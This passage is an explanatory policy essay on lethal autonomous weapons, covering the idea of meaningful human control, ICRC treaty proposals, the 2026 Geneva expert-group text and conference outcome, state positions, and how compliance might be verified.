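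Congress could let the standard vary between weapons and still make it strict for each one. Before approving a system, officials would have to write down what level of human judgment is appropriate for it. For a ship's gun, they might specify when automatic mode is allowed and require a crew trained on the gun's known errors. For a program that ranks buildings as targets, they might require a satellite picture less than 90 days old, ten minutes to review each target, and reviewers who reject at least 16 of 20 planted errors. Publishing such figures could help an enemy, but the Pentagon could give them to the defence committees in secret. The committees could then compare the figures with the records after a strike like the one on Minab.

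## "Meaningful human control" and the negotiations on a treaty

A Pentagon directive binds only American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Many governments and campaigners therefore want a treaty, usually one that requires "meaningful human control" over the use of force. This standard is stricter than requiring a human in the loop in that a hurried approval may not satisfy it, but looser in that a weapon might meet it without a person approving each target. After twelve years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed in September 2026 on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a list of possible rules. In November they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. They gave an expert group two more years to draft a document and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

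### What the term means

Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the researcher Heather Roff later explained the term with two premises. The first is that most people would not accept a machine that uses force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding what is happening, does not have real control, which is why the term includes the word "meaningful".

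No treaty defines "meaningful human control". The advocacy group Article 36 has listed its main elements as predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to judge and intervene in time, and accountability. By these criteria, people have meaningful human control over an attack if they know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to foresee the effects, can act in time to prevent the wrong ones, and can fairly be held accountable for the result.

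The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. A driver who would brake for a child controls the car, because what the driver does depends on the reasons for and against doing it. A driver who is having a seizure does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to people and machines working together, and set two conditions:

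- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
- **Tracing:** its acts must be traceable to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

One way to test for tracking is to ask whether the attack would change if a fact that ought to matter changed. In Minab, the Iranian authorities had turned part of a military base into a school, which was a decisive reason not to attack that part. The strike still went ahead, so the people, database and software behind it failed the tracking condition, even if a person made the final decision.

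### A missile, a mine and a drone

A guided missile fired at 250 metres per second takes just under seven minutes to reach a headquarters 100 km away. If a bus full of children stops outside in the sixth minute, a missile with no data link will still hit the building. The missile tracks the crew's reasons only as they stood at launch, but not much is likely to change in seven minutes, and a link that lets the crew divert the missile would solve most of the problem. The strike is easy to trace to the crew, because they chose the building and know what the missile does.

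The officer who lays a naval contact mine in a strait fully understands how it works, so its explosions can be traced to someone. But the officer lays it to keep out enemy warships, and the mine responds to any hull. It will sink a ferry, or a warship that arrives a year after the peace agreement. A 1907 treaty deals with part of this problem by requiring drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them, and moored ones to become harmless as soon as they break loose.

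The hardest case is the drone that searches twenty kilometres of road for missile launchers. The commander wants to destroy launchers because they fire missiles at cities. The drone responds to the shape of a vehicle, which is only loosely connected to that reason, so it may attack a tanker, or a launcher whose crew are trying to surrender. Tracing is also uncertain, because the developers may know which vehicles the classifier confuses while the commander knows who uses the road. Unless one of them knows both, nobody can foresee what the drone will do there.

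Limits on the drone can make both conditions easier to meet. If it may search only for half an hour, on a road that carries only military traffic, less can happen that should change the attack, and the commander has less to understand. A weapon that chooses its own targets might therefore still be under meaningful human control.

One difficulty with tracking is deciding whose reasons are relevant. The drones in the reported test near Bakhmut were instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and they seem to have followed their users' wishes closely. They met the tracking condition if only those wishes matter, but not if the relevant reasons include sparing a wounded soldier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, which favours the second interpretation, but governments at war disagree about what those reasons require. Both conditions are also matters of degree, and neither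 has a threshold that a court or an arms inspector could apply.

### How it differs from a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a fact about procedure, since either someone approved the engagement or nobody did. Meaningful human control depends on what the person knew and could have changed. The two standards can therefore disagree in both directions:

| | Probably lacks meaningful human control | Probably has it |
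|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | An analyst spends 20 seconds checking that the target is a man | An officer watches ten minutes of film and checks a second source |
| Nobody approves each target | Drones attack everything in an area that may contain civilians | A trained crew lets a ship's gun shoot down missiles on the open sea |

Many lawyers prefer the newer term, "meaningful human control", because a treaty that required only a human in the loop would permit the 20-second check and forbid the ship's gun (the top left and bottom right cells).

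The term still leaves the bottom row open to argument. Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks", and an attack can be larger than one engagement. One decision by the commander may be enough if a two-hour search of a road counts as a single attack, but not if every truck is a separate attack. Some supporters of the term want a person to approve every target, while others would accept limits set in advance, so governments can endorse meaningful human control without agreeing on which weapons to ban.

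### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). A weapon is unpredictable if its users cannot foresee its effects, because of either its design or how they use it. For example, a drone that keeps learning during a war may behave differently than it did in testing.

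The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests a ban on anti-personnel systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

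Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but unlike a tank, it can become a civilian object again, and it may be carrying its usual passengers by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC has also called for human supervision and for limits on the area, duration and scale of an attack and on the situations in which armies use these weapons.

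Under these rules, a Harpy could still hunt radars and a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles. A South Korean sentry gun could not shoot intruders by itself, and nobody could send a drone to choose among the propane tanks at a petrol station. The ban on targeting people would not protect tank crews, because the weapon reacts to the tank. The rules would also make autonomous weapons almost useless against a militia that fights from pickup trucks, because it has few objects that are military by nature.

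### The text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Three years of informal meetings led in 2016 to a standing Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the convention's members told this group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group could therefore write possible rules for a treaty without settling whether they would become one.

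The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the full passage and identifies several questions it leaves open.

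Shortly before the group adopted the report by consensus, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made two clarifications, which are recorded in a United Nations transcript. First, whether the description covers a system depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. Second, the description covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a class people have named, but not one for which people have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It therefore covers the launcher-hunting drone and, it seems, a Patriot battery in manual mode, because the battery could fire automatically.

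The word "combination" may widen what counts as a weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted version requires only that they be "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same, but EJIL: Talk! casts doubt on this, because a loose network of sensors, software and weapons can operate together without anyone having designed it as one system. If the definition includes such networks, it would close the gap in which a program at headquarters picks a truck and sends a drone to attack it, since the program and the drone would together count as the weapon. It could also cover equipment that has only the potential to feed data into an attack, and some governments would then have to carry out legal reviews of things they have never regarded as weapons.

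A system like Maven falls outside the description as long as an officer approves each target. The description depends only on whether a human intervenes, so the 20-second check would keep Lavender outside it as well.

The following week, In den Bosch told delegates that the agreed elements include a requirement of human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on accountability, according to a meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. "Meaningful human control" was too contentious for the talks, which in 2025 had used "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes disputes over the meaning of even that phrase.

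The text is weaker than the Red Cross wanted. The July draft prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. But it did not ban targeting people, and the drafters had dropped an earlier provision restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. Austria complained that a few delegations then forced through further changes in the last week, some of them fundamental, and deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the result a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

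Türkiye joined the consensus, but its delegate said that the references to human judgment and control set no new legal standard, do not require constant direct control, and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) find that the report places few direct obligations on the firms that develop these weapons, and they call for a new legal review whenever someone materially modifies a system.

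### The November conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. They decide by consensus, so in practice one objection can block any decision. Creutz (2026) had warned in May, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, that this lets a single great power block decisions.

| Governments | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Led the push for a legally binding protocol |
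| United States | Preferred voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | Rules should keep developing inside the convention, by consensus |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate inside the convention that keeps broad support |
| France and Germany | Proposed in 2022, with five other European states, to outlaw weapons wholly outside human control and regulate the rest |

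China's position is the hardest to interpret. In 2018 it listed five features of the weapons that concerned it, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they kept learning on their own. Few real weapons have all five features, so China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up much.

Ukraine has more at stake in a treaty than almost any other country. It is testing drones that select their own targets, and Russia is apparently using similar ones against Ukrainian cities. A treaty would protect those cities only if Russia joined and complied. If Ukraine joined and complied but Russia did not, Ukraine would give up a possible way to deal with jamming and its shortage of soldiers, and gain nothing in return.

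*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the week. Løvold openly supports a treaty, but the account is the most detailed available. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegations had put brackets around all the proposal's operative parts, the usual sign of an objection. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.

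At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer said whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

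The majority had already given up the binding protocol, partly to win over the United States, before the last exchange, when Russia's objections to single words made the headlines. Russia was therefore not solely responsible for the lack of a treaty.

JURIST reports that the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", and the group's task has indeed grown from listing elements of an instrument to drafting a whole one. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate, and any member can still block the draft or its legal form.

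### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists have published several counts of supportive states, which measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 that took this view. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number supporting such an instrument at 98. JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, a weaker claim than the title's. According to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiations.

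Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed to the September text. This is the largest number but the least informative, because it is the convention's entire membership and means only that nobody objected.

Support for negotiations has clearly grown, and about three-quarters of the members probably now favor them. The remaining members include the two governments whose consent would matter most on a battlefield.

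### New law or existing law

Opponents of a treaty point out that the law of war already applies to every weapon. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a gunner or a program carries it out. On this view, a special treaty would either repeat existing rules or forbid weapons that comply with them. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could be much better at reducing harm. A rule written for today's drones might also be a poor fit for the weapons of ten years from now.

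Supporters reply that general rules were made for human decisions and leave too much open. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and Türkiye's statement in Geneva unintentionally supports this concern. Türkiye refused to accept that the wording agreed in September reflects law binding on everyone. Neither Türkiye nor the United States is a party to the 1977 protocol that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. Governments that disagree about what existing law requires are unlikely all to be right that it is sufficient.

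A specific rule is also easier to apply than a general one. Under existing law, a commander must judge whether a bus borrowed by troops will still be a military target when the drone finds it. The ICRC's restriction would bar the commander from sending an autonomous weapon after any bus. A tired officer can follow that rule, though it will sometimes prevent a lawful attack.

The American alternative to a treaty is voluntary norms, which are quicker to write. Governments may also accept more detail in a document that isn't legally binding. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that more than 50 countries endorsed. But voluntary norms have been losing support too. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, more than 60 countries signed the document from a 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, but only 35 of the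 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor. Fear of binding law therefore can't fully explain the lack of progress in Geneva.

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that a "ban or bust" debate hides how much governments may already agree on. The argument has some merit, since the US directive already requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, which is close to one of the limits the ICRC wants. Governments could probably write that limit into an agreement now if they trusted each other to observe it.

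### Could an inspector tell?

A rule requiring human control could be harder to verify than limits on missiles or warheads, which arms inspectors can count or measure. Whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack may depend on one line of code, which an army could change in minutes.

An inspector visiting a base could try several ways to check that a type of drone attacks only after an operator approves the target.

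1. **Examine the hardware.** A drone with no antenna or cable cannot receive an approval in flight, as with the Russian drones found around Zaporizhzhia. But an antenna doesn't prove that the drone waits for one.
2. **Read the code.** The inspector can look for the step at which the program waits for an order. To confirm that the drones on the shelf run this same program, the inspector can compare digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the software.
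3. **Test it.** The inspector can cut the link and see whether the drone attacks a dummy target. An attack proves a violation. If nothing happens, the drone may still have a wartime mode that the test did not trigger.
4. **Check the records.** Each drone could store a record of every attack, with the operator's digital signature and the time of approval.

The records are the most promising, because they cover real attacks and don't require inspectors to examine every drone. If 5 per cent of attacks had no approval, an inspector who examined 60 records chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The recorded times would also show how long the officer had the target on the screen, which is some evidence of whether the control was meaningful.

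All four methods depend on cooperation. An army can install new software the day after an inspection, withhold records, or have a program sign for the operator. Governments also guard their code. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, and the United States would be very unlikely to show Russia how its drones recognise a tank. Neutral inspectors might help, but an enemy would gain a great deal from bribing one.

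Engineers could make cheating slower by moving the check out of the software. A separate chip in the fuse could keep the explosive from arming until the chip receives a signed code for one target. An army would have to open every drone to remove the check. The drone could still guide itself to the target despite jamming, because the code could arrive before the final approach.

A ban on weapons that target people would be no easier to verify by inspecting the software. A drone may carry a program that recognises people so that it can avoid them, and a trivial change could make it target them instead. Limits on time and area are easier to check using physical evidence. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes cannot search for two hours, and wreckage far outside the declared area is strong evidence of a breach.

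An inspector can therefore sometimes prove that a weapon doesn't require human approval, but can almost never prove that it does. A treaty could still be useful. Armies have largely observed the convention's ban on blinding laser weapons, even though it has no inspectors. But blinding lasers did little that other weapons couldn't. A government that believes autonomous drones will decide the next war has much more to gain by cheating, and more reason to suspect its rivals of cheating.

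### A treaty outside the convention

Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States have done this before with landmines. In May 1996 the parties to the same convention tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of the following year. They negotiated without a consensus rule, and 122 countries signed in December 1997.

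The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Its members have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and open trade in them has almost stopped, including among countries outside the treaty. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons hope it would stigmatize those weapons as the earlier treaty stigmatized mines.

The landmine treaty has become a less encouraging precedent. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending its participation. These countries had accepted the ban when they felt fairly safe. Governments that feel threatened are likely to want autonomous drones at least as much as they want mines.

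Mines were also easier to ban for other reasons. By the 1990s they had maimed civilians in dozens of countries, while the victims of autonomous weapons are few so far and hard to identify with certainty. An anti-personnel mine has only one function, so a government can destroy its stock in front of witnesses, but it can't do the same with an autonomous setting on a drone that it wants to keep for other purposes.

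A treaty among willing states would have a better chance if it were narrow. A general duty of meaningful human control would lead to years of argument over borderline cases, and would bind mainly countries that don't make the most advanced weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would restrict its members less. It would still allow missile defences and anti-radar weapons, and the argument that human control is too slow hardly applies when the targets are soldiers on foot. The Red Cross has already proposed wording for such a ban, and it is easy to understand what it forbids.

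Even a narrow treaty would not stop Russia's drones, and negotiating one could weaken the Geneva talks by drawing away the most committed governments. But those governments could keep working on the two-year mandate while preparing their own text, which would at least give the United States and Russia a reason to take the Geneva talks more seriously.
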